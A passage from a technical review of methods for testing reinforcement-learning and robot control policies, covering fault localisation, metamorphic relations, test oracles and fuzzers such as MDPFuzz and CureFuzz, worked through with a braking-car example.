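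The fuzzer found no unsafe runs in the block-stacking tasks. In the other tasks with uncertain outcomes, steering towards danger found many more unsafe runs than choosing outcomes at random. The best search algorithm, TarjanSafe, almost always decided whether a state was safe in a fraction of a second, against a time limit of 30 minutes. Jain and colleagues attribute this speed partly to luck in finding harmless cycles quickly. The result suggests that confirming that a crash was avoidable can take much less computation than confirming that steps were wasted, because an alternative policy only has to avoid crashing.

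TarjanSafe found at least one fault in 86% of the failed runs, and in almost all of those it found exactly one. Any failed run that starts in a safe state must contain a fault, so the other 14% presumably started in unsafe states or were too hard for the search. A run can contain several faults when outcomes are uncertain. An unsafe state is one where no policy can guarantee safety, but a lucky outcome can still return the run to a safe state, where the policy can make another mistake.

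### Limiting how much the alternative policy may change

Jain and colleagues also let the tester set a limit, r, on how many times the alternative policy may depart from the tested one in any run. If r = 1 is enough, changing a single decision would have prevented the failure.

The braking car's start at (8, 3) meets this limit. If the car brakes on the first step, it reaches (6, 2), and the tested policy then stops it at gap 1. One change is not enough from (5, 3), because braking there leads to (3, 2), where the tested policy would hold its speed and crash. The alternative therefore has to brake a second time.

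The limit can also change which decision is at fault. With r = 1, the fault is at (8, 3), because holding the speed there takes the car from a state where one change could prevent the crash to a state where two are needed. Without a limit, the fault is at (5, 3). A developer looking for the smallest repair may prefer to change the earlier decision, at (8, 3), but the decision at (5, 3) made the crash unavoidable.

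A small limit on the number of changed decisions missed many bugs and didn't make the search for them faster. Many safe alternatives repeat a cycle, and if that cycle includes a changed decision, each repetition counts as another change towards the limit. The limit did help the search finish when no safe alternative existed, because there were fewer alternatives to rule out.

Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, proved that TarjanSafe can also take exponentially long, a weakness that the first experiments did not reveal. This happens because it may examine the same state again for every path that leads there. Their example task has d layers, with 2d + 2 states but 2ᵈ paths. With 50 layers, that is 102 states and more than 10¹⁵ paths.

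An alternative algorithm works backwards from the crashes. It marks every crash as unsafe, then repeatedly marks any state in which every action can lead to a marked state, until there are none left to mark. For the braking car, it would mark (1, 2), where even braking hits the wall, and then (3, 3), where braking leads to (1, 2) and any other action hits the wall. The running time grows only linearly with the size of the model, but Schmalz and Jain found the method unusable in practice because there were too many unsafe states to mark.

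Their own algorithm, iPI, starts with a complete policy and changes as few decisions as it can whenever it discovers an unsafe state. It performed about as well as TarjanSafe on the earlier tasks and far better on a version of Flappy Bird that they chose to expose TarjanSafe's weakness. Its running time is at worst polynomial in the number of states, but planning can still be hard because even ten variables with ten values each give ten billion states.

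### Choosing starts that should be solvable

A tester can avoid these searches by using only starts from which failure should be avoidable. In MDPFuzz, Pang and colleagues count a crash as a bug only if its initial state is valid and an optimal policy would not crash from it. They do not search for an alternative policy after each crash. Instead, they argue for solvability task by task:

| Task | Why a crash should be avoidable |
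|---|---|
| CARLA (driving) | the tested car starts at rest and other vehicles will not cause a crash, so it can simply stay where it is |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | every aircraft flies below 1,100 feet per second, and the test excludes unsolvable starts |
| Coop Navi (several agents) | the agents start apart and at rest |
| Bipedal Walker (two-legged robot) | the first 20 frames are flat, and there is flat ground between any two obstacles |

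Each test then needs much less computation, but the verdict can be trusted only if the argument is sound. The CARLA argument is convincing if the other vehicles behave as assumed, although it shows only that the car could have avoided a collision by not making the journey. For ACAS Xu, the speed limit alone is not enough, because two aircraft can start so close together that no permitted turn would separate them in time. Pang and colleagues say they guarantee that a collision can be avoided from every starting state, but do not explain how they check this.

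*Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) presents AIProbe, a tool that checks each start separately. It gives the same task to the tested agent and to an independent planner, which tries sequences of actions in the simulator. If the planner succeeds and the agent fails, AIProbe reports an agent error. If the planner can't find a safe solution either, AIProbe reports an environment error.

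In Lava, where an agent must cross a grid without stepping into lava, the planner found no safe route in an average of 6,815 out of 10,000 random tasks. The standard agent completed all the others, so none of its failures were its own fault. In Coop Navi, there were about 48 environment errors and 98 agent errors per 10,000 tasks, so about a third of the failures were apparently unavoidable. In ACAS Xu, the planner found no solution for about 25 of 10,000 tasks. Mehta and colleagues generated their own tasks, so these figures do not show that any of the starts in MDPFuzz were unsolvable, but they are a good reason for testers to check whether a start can be solved.

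A solution from the planner proves that the task was solvable, at least in a simulator without randomness, where the planner can't have succeeded by luck. A failed search is weaker evidence, because the planner may have stopped too soon. AIProbe gives its main search 1.5 hours per task and follows a failure with a more systematic search, but no search can try every possibility in a task with continuous positions and speeds. Some "environment errors" may therefore be agent mistakes that a better planner would have exposed.

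### From a faulty policy to its cause

A tester can confirm a bug without knowing why the policy behaves badly. The training program may contain a mistake, the reward may encourage the wrong behaviour, or the policy may have seen too few similar situations. Mehta and colleagues demonstrated this with deliberately defective agents in Lava. One agent had no information about where the lava was, another received no penalty for stepping into it, and a third had both defects. Each failed an average of 2,137.8 solvable tasks, so a tester could not tell from the count which defect an agent had. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that AIProbe does not identify the modelling or training step responsible.

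*A Test Oracle for Reinforcement Learning Software* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) tests the training program itself. It gives the program simple tasks with known solutions and checks whether the resulting policies behave as they should. The tasks come from Lyapunov stability theory, a branch of control theory that studies whether a system settles down. In this theory, a stable system has an "energy" that falls at every step until the system comes to rest.

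One example is a system whose state is a single number, x. An action a changes the state to x + a, and the energy is x². The policy a = −x/2 halves x at each step, so a system that starts at 4 moves to 2 and its energy falls from 16 to 4. A policy that chose a = 1 at x = 4 would raise the energy to 25, which is a sign that training went wrong.

The oracle generates 20 random systems of this kind, each with two numbers in its state and a known controller that brings it to rest. It turns each system into a training task whose reward rises as the energy falls and the state gets closer to rest. The program under test then trains one policy per task. The oracle runs each policy for one step from each of 800 random states in its task and checks whether the energy falls. A policy is good if the energy falls in at least a share ϑ of the states, and the program passes if at least a share θ of its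 policies are good. Every task is solvable by construction, so a failure can't be blamed on the environment.

Zhang and colleagues tried the oracle on 112 versions of three widely used training programs, A2C, PPO and TD3. Half of the versions contained bugs. They compared several thresholds with a panel of three people, who examined recordings of the trained policies on two standard control tasks:

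| Judge | Buggy versions flagged (of 56) | Correct versions flagged (of 56) |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle, ϑ = 100%, θ = 75% | 45 | 15 |
| Oracle, ϑ = 97.5%, θ = 75% | 36 | 2 |
| Oracle, ϑ = 95%, θ = 75% | 34 | 0 |
| Human panel | 38 | 38 |

The panel flagged as many correct versions as buggy ones, so its verdicts were no better than guessing. This is partly because it had to flag a version if any of its six recordings looked abnormal. A panel that could weigh all six together might have done better.

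Zhang and colleagues consider the strictest setting in the table the best overall, but all 15 of its false alarms were for TD3 and included every correct version of TD3 in the experiment, so the setting would be useless for testing that program. Relaxing ϑ to 95% removed the false alarms, but the oracle then missed 22 of the 56 buggy versions, including 14 of the 22 for PPO.

The absence of false alarms is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the 56 correct versions are three programs with harmless instructions added to make enough copies. A tester with a fourth program would have to find suitable thresholds for it, preferably using a version already known to work.

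The oracle also supplies its own tasks and rewards, so it can detect a mistake in how a program learns but not one in the reward a developer wrote for the real task. If the braking car's designers trained a policy with a program that passed this test, the policy could still learn to drive into the wall, because their reward would be the same.

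## How can a run be judged when nobody can state the correct result?

Most of the oracles described so far need a written definition of failure, and confirming that a failure was avoidable requires a better run for comparison. Testers often have neither. Nobody can write down the exact path a robot's hand should take to an apple, and a search for a better run may take too long. Software testers call this the oracle problem. They can run the system but have no practical way to tell whether the result is right. Valle and colleagues saved a lot of writing by generating checks with MANGO, but each check still has to specify the correct result.

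Metamorphic testing, which dates from 1998, compares runs with each other instead of with a known correct result. Suppose a travel website lists 40 hotels in Oslo. A tester can't easily check whether the list is right. But if the tester adds the filter "with a pool", every hotel in the new list should also be in the old one. If a hotel appears only in the new list, at least one of the lists is wrong.

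A rule of this kind is a metamorphic relation. Gross and colleagues write it as

R_in(x, y) ⇒ R_out(f(x), f(y))

where f is the system under test and x and y are two inputs. For the website, R_in means that y is the search x with an extra filter, and R_out means that f(y) is a subset of f(x). For a policy, x and y can be two initial states, and f(x) is the record of the run from x.

Gross and colleagues stress that satisfying a relation is necessary for correctness but not sufficient. For example, a hotel search website that never returned any results would satisfy the filter relation.

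### Making the start easier

Writing a metamorphic relation for a policy is harder than for a search engine, because two very different runs can both be good. *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) proposes comparing how hard two starting states are. A state t relaxes a state s, meaning it is at least as easy, if for every policy used from s, some policy succeeds from t whenever the first succeeds from s with the same random seed. If the tested policy succeeds from s but fails from t, the failure was avoidable.

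For the braking car, a larger gap at the same speed is easier. The tested policy stops one cell from the wall when it starts from (8, 2), but crashes from (9, 2). Repeating the five actions of the safe run from (9, 2) would have stopped the car two cells from the wall. Steinmetz and colleagues call a state a bug only if there is a better alternative to what the policy did. The safe run from the harder start provides one, so the tester doesn't have to search for it.

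When the environment is random, the tester compares probabilities instead. Let F^π(s) be the probability that the tested policy fails from s, and F*(s) the lowest probability that any policy could achieve. If the tested policy fails more often from the easier start t, then

F^π(t) > F^π(s) ≥ F*(s) ≥ F*(t).

The middle step holds because no policy can beat the best one, and the last holds because t is easier. The tested policy therefore fails from t more often than the best policy would.

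Eniser and colleagues tried this on three simulated tasks. In Highway, where a car drives through traffic on a two-lane road, they made a state harder by adding another car at a safe distance. In Lunar Lander they raised the ground, which leaves less time to land, and in Bipedal Walker they made it rougher. When the policy failed from a test state, their program tried up to 500 harder versions of that state with the same random seed and reported a bug if the policy succeeded from any of them.

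Highway was small enough that the avoidable failures could be identified exactly. On average, the method confirmed 71.2 of the 79.8 avoidable failures, while a rule requiring the policy to choose the same first action in the easier state as in the harder one identified only 40.3. That rule can also raise false alarms when a different action works just as well. In Lunar Lander, a search showed that at least half of the failures were unavoidable, so treating every crash as a bug would have been wrong at least half the time.

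Fixing the seed makes the comparison fast, but a policy can fail under one seed because of a decision that is best on average. For example, a driver who takes the shorter road and meets a fallen tree may still have made the right choice, even though the longer road would have been better that day. Such cases seem to have been rare in Lunar Lander, where 98% of the reported bugs were still bugs when Eniser and colleagues compared failure rates over 50 runs.

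They recommend only small changes, because a policy that passes from one start will rarely fail from a much easier one. The size of the change also matters for the braking car, but for a different reason. At speed 2, the policy passes from every even gap and crashes from every odd one, so adding one cell to a gap of 8 reveals the fault, but adding two does not.

Eniser and colleagues wrote their relaxations by hand. Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, derived them automatically for planning puzzles, where the rules of the task are available to the program. Their method also calculates a number D(s, t), which is a guaranteed minimum for how much cheaper the goal is to reach from t than from s. If c^π(s) is what the policy spends from s, then t is a bug when

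c^π(s) − c^π(t) < D(s, t).

Suppose the goal is at least D = 3 steps closer from t than from s, and the policy takes 10 steps from s and 9 from t. The goal can be reached from t in at most 7 steps, so the policy wasted at least 2. D can also be negative. If D = −2, t is at most 2 steps farther from the goal than s, so if the policy takes 5 more steps from t than from s, at least 3 of its steps from t are unnecessary.

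### Comparing returns

A policy can also do worse than it should without crashing. In *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs* (2025), Eniser, Lin and colleagues replaced the probability of failure with the expected return, which should be at least as high from an easier start as from a harder one. They ran the policy N times from each start and reported a bug only if the easier start gave the lower return in all N pairs.

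This rule is cautious. If the policy did equally well from both starts and ties never occurred, it would do worse from the easier start in all ten pairs about once in a thousand comparisons. But the rule also misses real faults. With N = 10, a policy that did worse from the easier start in 90% of pairs would have only a 35% chance of being reported.

The variant also depends on a sensible reward. The braking car's safe run from (8, 2) and its crash from (9, 2) both have a return of 2, so comparing returns would miss a fault that comparing whether each run crashes would find.

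Eniser and colleagues then used the bug states as extra starting points during training. Compared with ordinary training, this clearly reduced the number of bugs in two of six tasks, slightly reduced it in two others, and had mixed results in the remaining two.

### Five relations for robots that follow instructions

Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, are a natural use for metamorphic testing. An end-state oracle can check whether the robot is holding the apple, but not whether it took a sensible path. Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots*, defined five relations between the path of the robot's hand in an original run and its path in a changed one:

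| Change to the test | What should happen to the path |
|---|---|
| Replace the verb with a synonym ("pick" becomes "grab") | d ≤ δ |
| Add an irrelevant object | d ≤ δ |
| Change the brightness of the light | d ≤ δ |
| Negate the instruction ("don't pick the apple") | d ≥ δ |
| Move the target object by a distance m | αm ≤ d ≤ βm |

Here d is the Fréchet distance between the two paths. If a person walks along one path and a dog along the other, each at any speed but never backwards, d is the length of the shortest leash that lets both finish. The tester chooses the threshold δ and the limits α and β.

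Valle and colleagues tested five models on four tasks with two simulated robots. They began with 1,864 runs that the end-state oracle had passed and made all five changes to each, which gave 9,320 pairs. They then applied both kinds of oracle to the changed runs:

| Threshold | Only the end-state oracle reported a failure | Only a relation was violated | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 640 | 3,527 | 3,655 |
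| 20 cm | 1,776 | 1,991 | 2,519 |
| 30 cm | 2,877 | 882 | 1,418 |

The totals in the middle column mostly reflect where Valle and colleagues set the three thresholds, which was at roughly the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the distances in a preliminary analysis. One would therefore expect about 80%, 50% and 20% of pairs to exceed them, and the actual shares of violations were 77%, 48% and 25%. Valle and colleagues describe violations as potential faults, so the column is not a count of defects that the end-state oracle missed.

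Violations were also only weakly related to whether the robot completed its task. The end-state oracle marked 46% of all changed runs as failures, compared with 51% of the runs that violated a relation at the 10 cm threshold and 62% at 30 cm. Relations would therefore be a poor substitute for an end-state check, but they may still find other kinds of fault.

Two experts watched videos of 192 failures, half from each oracle, to see what each had found. The failures that only the end-state oracle detected were mostly unfinished tasks and wrong sequences of actions, such as when the robot had not lifted an object high enough or had not released it. Only the relations detected roundabout paths, jerky movements and collisions in runs that ended successfully. The sample was meant to cover many models, tasks and relations, so it doesn't show what share of all the violations were real faults.

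At the 30 cm threshold, adding an irrelevant object caused the most violations in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Some of these robots made needless detours. However, the new object was only 10 cm from the target, and a careful robot might need to change its approach to avoid knocking it over.

### Relations fitted to one agent

A tester can also fit the thresholds to a particular policy. *MDPMORPH* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) defines nine relations meant to suit many tasks. Three limit how much the first action may change after a slight change to the start, and three limit how much the end of the run may change. In both groups, the slight change can be random noise, a fixed shift or a change of scale. The other three relations compare two runs from the same start.

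For each relation, Li and colleagues began with a threshold of zero and raised it whenever the original agent violated the relation, until there were no more violations. They then damaged copies of the agent's neural network, for example by shuffling weights or removing a layer. A damaged copy, called a mutant, counted as detected if it violated the relation in at least one of 100 pairs of runs. These are the average shares of mutants detected:

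| Relation | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Bipedal Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar starts give similar first actions (three versions) | 74–77% | 84–88% | 79–94% |
| A longer run from the same start earns more reward | 68% | 96% | 70% |
| Similar starts lead to similar final states (three versions) | 54–63% | 100% | 90–91% |
| The same start gives similar state sequences | 87% | 83% | 80% |
| The same start gives similar reward sequences | 96% | 97% | 96% |

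The overall average was 84%, and at least one relation detected every mutant. But most of the mutants were badly damaged. The original agents completed 90% to 96% of their tasks, while the mutants averaged 7% in Cart Pole, 42% in Lunar Lander and 21% in Bipedal Walker. Only 9 of 240 mutants completed as many tasks as the original, so counting completed tasks would have flagged the other 96%, although some of the smaller differences could be chance. Subtler faults would test the relations better.

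Under the fitted thresholds, everything the original agent does also counts as correct, including the runs in which it fails. Li and colleagues therefore recommend them only for regression testing, which checks whether a later version of a system has new faults.

### Using relations to change the policy's decisions

Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, used relations to test whether a policy applies what it has learned to similar situations. Their program, LEGIBLE, first extracts simple rules from the policy's behaviour. One rule from the game PAC-Man was not to go north if there is a wall to the north and no food in that direction. The program rotates the rule in 90-degree steps to get versions for east, south and west. It then reruns the policy, blocking any action the rules forbid. If the average return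 rises significantly, the policy had learned the rule for some directions but not all.

Across six PAC-Man levels and five driving tasks, between 5% and 16% of the rule sets revealed a weakness. Rules generated at random did better in three of the driving tasks. Tappler and colleagues suggest that their relations may not have suited these environments. The 5% figure comes from one of those three tasks and is especially weak evidence, because the significance test they used can produce nearly that many positive results by chance.

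Stronger evidence comes from combining the successful rule sets, which raised the average return in all eleven environments. In the smallest PAC-Man level, the average rose from 1,024 to 1,269, whereas training the policy for twice as long left it at 1,018. The policies evidently had weaknesses that more training did not remove.

This method uses the reward to decide whether a change is an improvement. That could be dangerous with the braking car's reward, because some crashes receive a higher reward than any safe stop from the same start.

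### When the relation itself is wrong

A relation that is true for one requirement can be false for another. A larger gap makes it easier for the braking car to avoid the wall. But suppose the car must stop within one cell of the wall in at most five steps. The tested policy does this from (8, 2). No policy can do it from (11, 2), because the car can travel at most 3 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 9 cells and still stop in time, which leaves it 2 cells from the wall. A tester who assumed that a larger gap was easier here too would blame the policy for a failure that no policy could avoid.

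Gross and colleagues may have had a similar problem in Cart Pole. They treated a start as easier if the pole was closer to vertical, and found more than 100 bugs. That assumption is sound if the pole starts at rest, but if it starts in motion, the relation also has to include its velocity. A pole that leans left while swinging to the right can be harder to save if it starts closer to vertical, because the swing may carry it over to the other side.

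Some of the relations in MDPMorph have obvious exceptions. Every safe stop in the braking-car example ends with a reward of −1, so the complete run always earns less than the same run without its last step. A policy that can only choose between separate actions, such as holding the speed or braking, must also have some point at which a tiny change in the state switches the action. Li and colleagues keep their changes to the starting state below 0.02 in such cases, which makes crossing that point less likely but can't rule it out.

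### When chance looks like a fault

Two runs from the same start can differ even if the policy is perfect. On the icy road, where braking fails one time in ten, the tested policy starts from (8, 1), reaches (2, 1) and brakes. The car then stops at gap 2 with probability 0.9, stops at gap 1 with probability 0.09, or crashes with probability 0.01. Two runs therefore follow different state sequences with probability

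1 − (0.9² + 0.09² + 0.01²) ≈ 0.18.

A tester who required identical sequences would report a violation in 18% of pairs. In *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with MDPMORPH*, Li, Zheng and colleagues describe a Cart Pole mutant that balanced the pole in one run and let it fall in another from the same start. They take this as a sign of a flawed policy that small disturbances can upset. That is reasonable because the undamaged agent passed the same check. Without such a comparison, one pair of runs would be weak evidence, and their tool runs each pair only once by default.

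Differences in observed failure rates can also arise by chance. Suppose a policy's true failure rate is 10% from both an easier start and a harder one. In 50 independent runs from each, the harder start will look safer about 43% of the time. A program that tries hundreds of harder starts and accepts any apparent difference would almost certainly find one, even if all the true rates were equal. Eniser and colleagues leave a proper statistical test to future work.

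As a precaution, testers can repeat the unchanged test several times and measure how much the runs differ. Valle and colleagues fixed the seed that set up each scene, but some of their models also generate movements from random noise. If two runs with the instruction "pick the apple" typically end up 12 cm apart, a 10 cm threshold will flag harmless variation. A 20 cm threshold would remove many of those false alarms but miss any real fault that moves the hand by 15 cm.

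### When both runs are wrong

If a policy makes the same mistake in both runs, the relation may still hold. A robot that ignored its instructions and always moved its hand along the same path would satisfy the relations for synonyms, extra objects and lighting, but it would violate those that require the path to change. Valle and colleagues also avoided this problem by starting only from runs that had passed an end-state check, but somebody still had to write that check.

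The braking car has this weakness at speed 3, where the policy crashes from every gap, so there is no successful run to compare with. Of the policy's 11 avoidable crashes from gaps of 1 to 10, comparing gaps confirms only the 4 at speed 2.

One step of search would confirm that the other seven crashes were avoidable. If the car brakes once from (g, 3), it reaches (g − 2, 2). For gaps of 4 to 10, that leaves a gap of at least 2 at speed 2, which is no harder than (2, 2), a state from which the tested policy stops safely.

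Eisenhut and colleagues found that search and relations complement each other in larger tasks too. In a puzzle called Satellite, comparing each test state with up to ten altered versions confirmed bugs in 42.7% of the states. The best search-based oracle confirmed bugs in 54.5%, and combining the two methods confirmed them in 58.1%. In Gripper, the comparisons confirmed bugs in only 11.0% of the states, while search reached 84.1% with or without relations.

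Better runs can also come from versions of the policy saved during its training, as in *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing* (Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann, 2026). If an earlier version does better than the tested policy from the same state, that state is a bug. The method can also switch between versions during a run, so an earlier version can help even if it never reaches the goal by itself. On planning puzzles, the method was competitive with the best existing oracles, and combining it with them worked better still. For the braking car, one saved version that braked in time from speed 3 would expose the fault, but if every version braked too late, the tester would still need a search.

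## How are failing initial states searched for, and what have the searches found?

An oracle can judge any run, but the tester still has to choose the initial states. The braking car has only 30 initial states with a gap of 1 to 10 and a speed of 1 to 3, so a tester can try them all. An initial state in the CARLA driving tests sets the positions and angles of 100 vehicles and takes 406 numbers to specify. In 12 hours, Pang and colleagues tested only about 3,500 of these initial states.

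The simplest approach, random testing, draws initial states at random. This works when failures are common, but if a policy fails from one start in a thousand, nearly all the tests will pass.

Most of the alternatives come from fuzzing, a way of testing ordinary software. A fuzzer keeps a pool of inputs, picks one, changes it slightly and runs the program on the result. The change is called a mutation. If the program crashes, the fuzzer has found a bug. If it doesn't crash but executes code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer adds the new input to the pool and builds on it later. (Fuzzing papers call the inputs in the pool "seeds", which have nothing to do with the random seeds that make a simulation repeatable.)

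When the program being tested is a policy, the test input is an initial state. Deciding which passing initial states to keep is difficult because a neural network executes much the same code whatever action it chooses.

### How MDPFuzz works

MDPFuzz, which Pang and colleagues published in 2022, keeps passing starts for two reasons: a low return or an unfamiliar state sequence. It works like this:

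1. For two hours, draw random starts, run the policy from each and put them in the pool.
2. Pick a start from the pool, with a probability proportional to its sensitivity.
3. Mutate it, check that the result is a valid start, and run the policy.
4. If the policy crashes, add the new start to the list of failures.
5. If it doesn't crash, add the new start to the pool if its return is lower than the original's or its state sequence has a low density.
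6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for 12 hours.

Sensitivity measures how much the return changes when the start changes a little. If Δ is a small random change and ‖Δ‖ is its size,

sensitivity(s₀) = |G(s₀) − G(s₀ + Δ)| / ‖Δ‖

For the braking car, the start (8, 1) has a return of −1 and (8, 2) has a return of 2. If Δ adds 1 to the speed, the sensitivity of (8, 1) is 3. If Δ adds 1 to the gap, the sensitivity is 0, because (9, 1) also has a return of −1. The estimate therefore depends heavily on which change the program tries.

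It can also miss a crash right next to a safe start. The safe run from (8, 2) and the crash from (9, 2) both have a return of 2, so if Δ adds one cell to the gap, (8, 2) gets a sensitivity of 0 and MDPFuzz would never pick it from the pool.

Density measures how familiar a state sequence is. The obvious way to find out is to compare each new run with every stored one, but with 1,000 stored CARLA runs this took 54 seconds per run, and the time grows with the pool. Pang and colleagues instead estimate how common each state is among those already recorded, p(sₜ), and how common each pair of successive states is, p(sₜ, sₜ₊₁). By the Markov property, these are enough to give the density of a whole run:

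density = p(s₀) × p(s₀, s₁)/p(s₀) × p(s₁, s₂)/p(s₁) × …

Each ratio estimates how likely the next state is, given the present one. The program needs only two Gaussian mixture models, one for states and one for pairs, however long the run is. A Gaussian mixture adds up several bell-shaped curves to fit the data. The calculation takes 0.25 seconds for the same CARLA runs, whatever the size of the pool.

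Suppose the models have been fitted to just one run of the braking car, from (8, 2). A run from (6, 2) has a different start but passes only through states already in the first run, so its density is high. A run from (8, 1) passes through many states at speed 1 that the first run did not include. Its density is low, so MDPFuzz keeps the start whatever its return. MDPFuzz then updates both models, so similar runs will have a higher density in future.

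### What MDPFuzz found

These are the averages of three 12-hour campaigns on each of five policies:

| Task | How the policy learned | Mutated starts | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | reinforcement learning | 3,477 | 161.7 |
| CARLA | imitation learning | 3,167 | 88.0 |
| ACAS Xu | supervised learning | 161,543 | 135.7 |
| Coop Navi | multi-agent reinforcement learning | 531,200 | 80.7 |
| Bipedal Walker | reinforcement learning | 6,602 | 124.0 |

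Because MDPFuzz looks for trouble, dividing the crashes by the starts does not give the rate at which a policy would fail in use.

Pang and colleagues did not include a random-testing baseline, but the two hours of random sampling before each campaign allow a rough estimate of one. For the first CARLA policy, the sampling produced one crash. At that rate, 12 hours of random testing would have found about six crashes, compared with 162 for MDPFuzz.

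Pang and colleagues compared MDPFuzz with a version that ignored density and kept a start only if its return fell. Both versions began with the same pool, and the full version found more crashes in every task. In ACAS Xu, the two were close for the first four hours, but then the simpler version found almost nothing new and soon ran out of starts. The full version found 37 more crashes in the remaining eight hours. They took this as strong evidence that density guidance works.

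### The replication study

Mazouni and Gotlieb checked these results by running the original code, with and without corrections, and then writing their own version from the published description.

The original code had several faults. One of the two Coop Navi bugs described earlier filled the pool with final states, and the other stopped the program from ever measuring sensitivity properly. In Bipedal Walker, somebody had disabled the lines that make sure a mutation changes something, and about 20% of mutations changed nothing.

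The code also calculated density differently from the paper. It capped each ratio at 1, as if it were a probability, although a ratio of densities can be much larger. It updated the models with only some of the states in each run, which Pang and colleagues said was a deliberate compromise between speed and accuracy.

The most important problem may have been with the comparison. The released code included the simpler fuzzer only for Bipedal Walker, and that version still calculated every density, even though it didn't use the results. The unnecessary calculations would leave time for fewer tests in a time-limited campaign. Mazouni and Gotlieb suspect that the original experiments slowed the simpler fuzzer in the same way, because Pang and colleagues suggested building it like that when asked.

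With the corrected code and no wasted calculations, the simpler fuzzer found more failures than MDPFuzz in three of the four original tasks, while MDPFuzz did better in CARLA. In Coop Navi, MDPFuzz did better only when at least one of the bugs remained, which suggests that the bugs affected the published results.

In their own version, Mazouni and Gotlieb added Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Taxi, and gave each method 5,000 tests per task instead of a fixed time. The simpler fuzzer no longer benefited from its speed, but it still found at least as many failures as MDPFuzz in all seven tasks. It found 33% more in CARLA and 175% more in ACAS Xu, although its ACAS Xu results varied a lot between the five repetitions. Both fuzzers beat random testing in every task except Lunar Lander, where all three methods did about equally well.

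MDPFuzz also took more than twice as long as the simpler fuzzer to run the same number of tests, except in CARLA, where the simulation itself is slow.

The formula may be one reason for the disappointing results. In a run of 100 states, it multiplies p(s₀) by 99 ratios, whose product is about 6 × 10²⁹ if every ratio is 2 and about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ if every ratio is 0.5. Mazouni and Gotlieb found that most densities were either close to zero or extremely large. Changing the threshold from 0.01 to 1 therefore made little difference, and none of 20 combinations of the other two settings was clearly best.

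Density also has no effect on which start MDPFuzz picks next. A start whose run is unfamiliar gets into the pool, but MDPFuzz rarely mutates it unless its sensitivity is also high.

Lunar Lander is a puzzling exception to the fuzzers' success. Mazouni and Gotlieb ran the policy from 4 million evenly spaced starts and found that about 0.5% failed, with many of the failures close together. This clustering should help a fuzzer, because small changes to one failing start often lead to another. The misleading low returns that Lin and colleagues later mapped in Lunar Lander may explain the exception, though their policy and range of starts were different.

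The replication thus supports the basic idea of mutating promising starts, but not the density guidance, which was MDPFuzz's main innovation.

### CureFuzz and prediction error

CureFuzz, by He and colleagues, replaces density with a measure called curiosity. It uses two small neural networks with the same structure. The target network, T, has random weights that never change. The predictor, P, learns to give the same output as T for every state that the fuzzer encounters. The novelty of a state is the difference between their outputs:

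novelty(s) = ‖T(s) − P(s)‖²

The output of T has no meaning, but P can learn to copy it only for states like those it has already received, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar state. For example, if T outputs 3 for some state and P outputs 1, the novelty is (3 − 1)² = 4. After more training on similar states, P might output 2.5, and the novelty would fall to 0.25. The novelty of a run, n, is the average over its states.

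CureFuzz picks starts from the pool with a probability proportional to

E = e^(−αG) + e^(βn) + γd

where G is the return and α, β and γ are scaling factors. To get d, the program changes the start slightly, runs the policy again and measures the distance between the two final states. For the braking car, this is an improvement on comparing returns. The runs from (8, 2) and (9, 2) have the same return, but they end in (1, 0) and (0, 1), so d is about 1.4 and not 0.

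He and colleagues ran five 12-hour campaigns per policy. They also tested G-Model, which trains a generative model to propose new starts, and a version of CureFuzz without the novelty measure. These are the average numbers of crashes:

| Task | MDPFuzz | G-Model | CureFuzz | CureFuzz without novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA (reinforcement learning) | 120 | 158 | 295 | 46 |
| CARLA (imitation learning) | 86 | 113 | 181 | 53 |
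| ACAS Xu | 183 | 138 | 268 | 46 |
| Coop Navi | 52 | 185 | 85 | 29 |
| Bipedal Walker | 126 | 281 | 658 | 367 |

CureFuzz found the most crashes in every task except Coop Navi, where G-Model found more than twice as many as CureFuzz, mostly with the agents near the edge of the permitted area.

The replication's criticisms of density guidance don't carry over directly to CureFuzz. CureFuzz averages its errors instead of multiplying them, so the result doesn't shrink towards zero or grow towards infinity. Its calculations took at most about 0.01 seconds per test, compared with almost a second for MDPFuzz in some tasks. CureFuzz also uses novelty to pick starts, not just to decide which ones to keep. Mazouni and Gotlieb themselves say that extending their conclusion to other kinds of coverage guidance would take more research.

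The doubts about the comparison with MDPFuzz are harder to dismiss. He and colleagues used the MDPFuzz code that Pang and colleagues had released, so their baseline may have had the same bugs. They did not compare CureFuzz with the simpler fuzzer from the replication or with random testing. In ACAS Xu, CureFuzz found 46% more crashes than MDPFuzz, but the simpler fuzzer beat MDPFuzz by 175% in the replication. The percentages are not directly comparable, because one experiment limited the time and the other the number of tests, but beating MDPFuzz is weak evidence by itself that a fuzzer is good. The evidence for CureFuzz is stronger in CARLA, where it found more than twice as many crashes as MDPFuzz.

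Removing the novelty measure greatly reduced the number of crashes, which suggests that the measure helps, but the reduced version may have been a weak form of fuzzing without novelty. It did worse than MDPFuzz in four of the five tasks, while the replication's simpler fuzzer never did worse than MDPFuzz.

### Starting from hard tasks

Prior Random Testing (PRT), from Lin and colleagues, relies on prior knowledge of where failures are likely, so they call it failure-based testing. A tester usually has some idea of what makes a task difficult. For example, it's harder to balance a pole if the cart is already moving fast, and harder to land a spacecraft after a strong push. With PRT, the tester tries the initial states that should be hardest and spreads the remaining tests evenly.

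PRT looks for starts that are far from all earlier tests. Suppose a start is a single number between 0 and 1, and the tester has already tried 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The middle of the largest gap between tests is 0.5, which is 0.2 away from the nearest test. But 1 is 0.3 away, so PRT tries a value near 1 next, and then one near 0.5. The ends of the range get priority because a point there has a neighbour on only one side.

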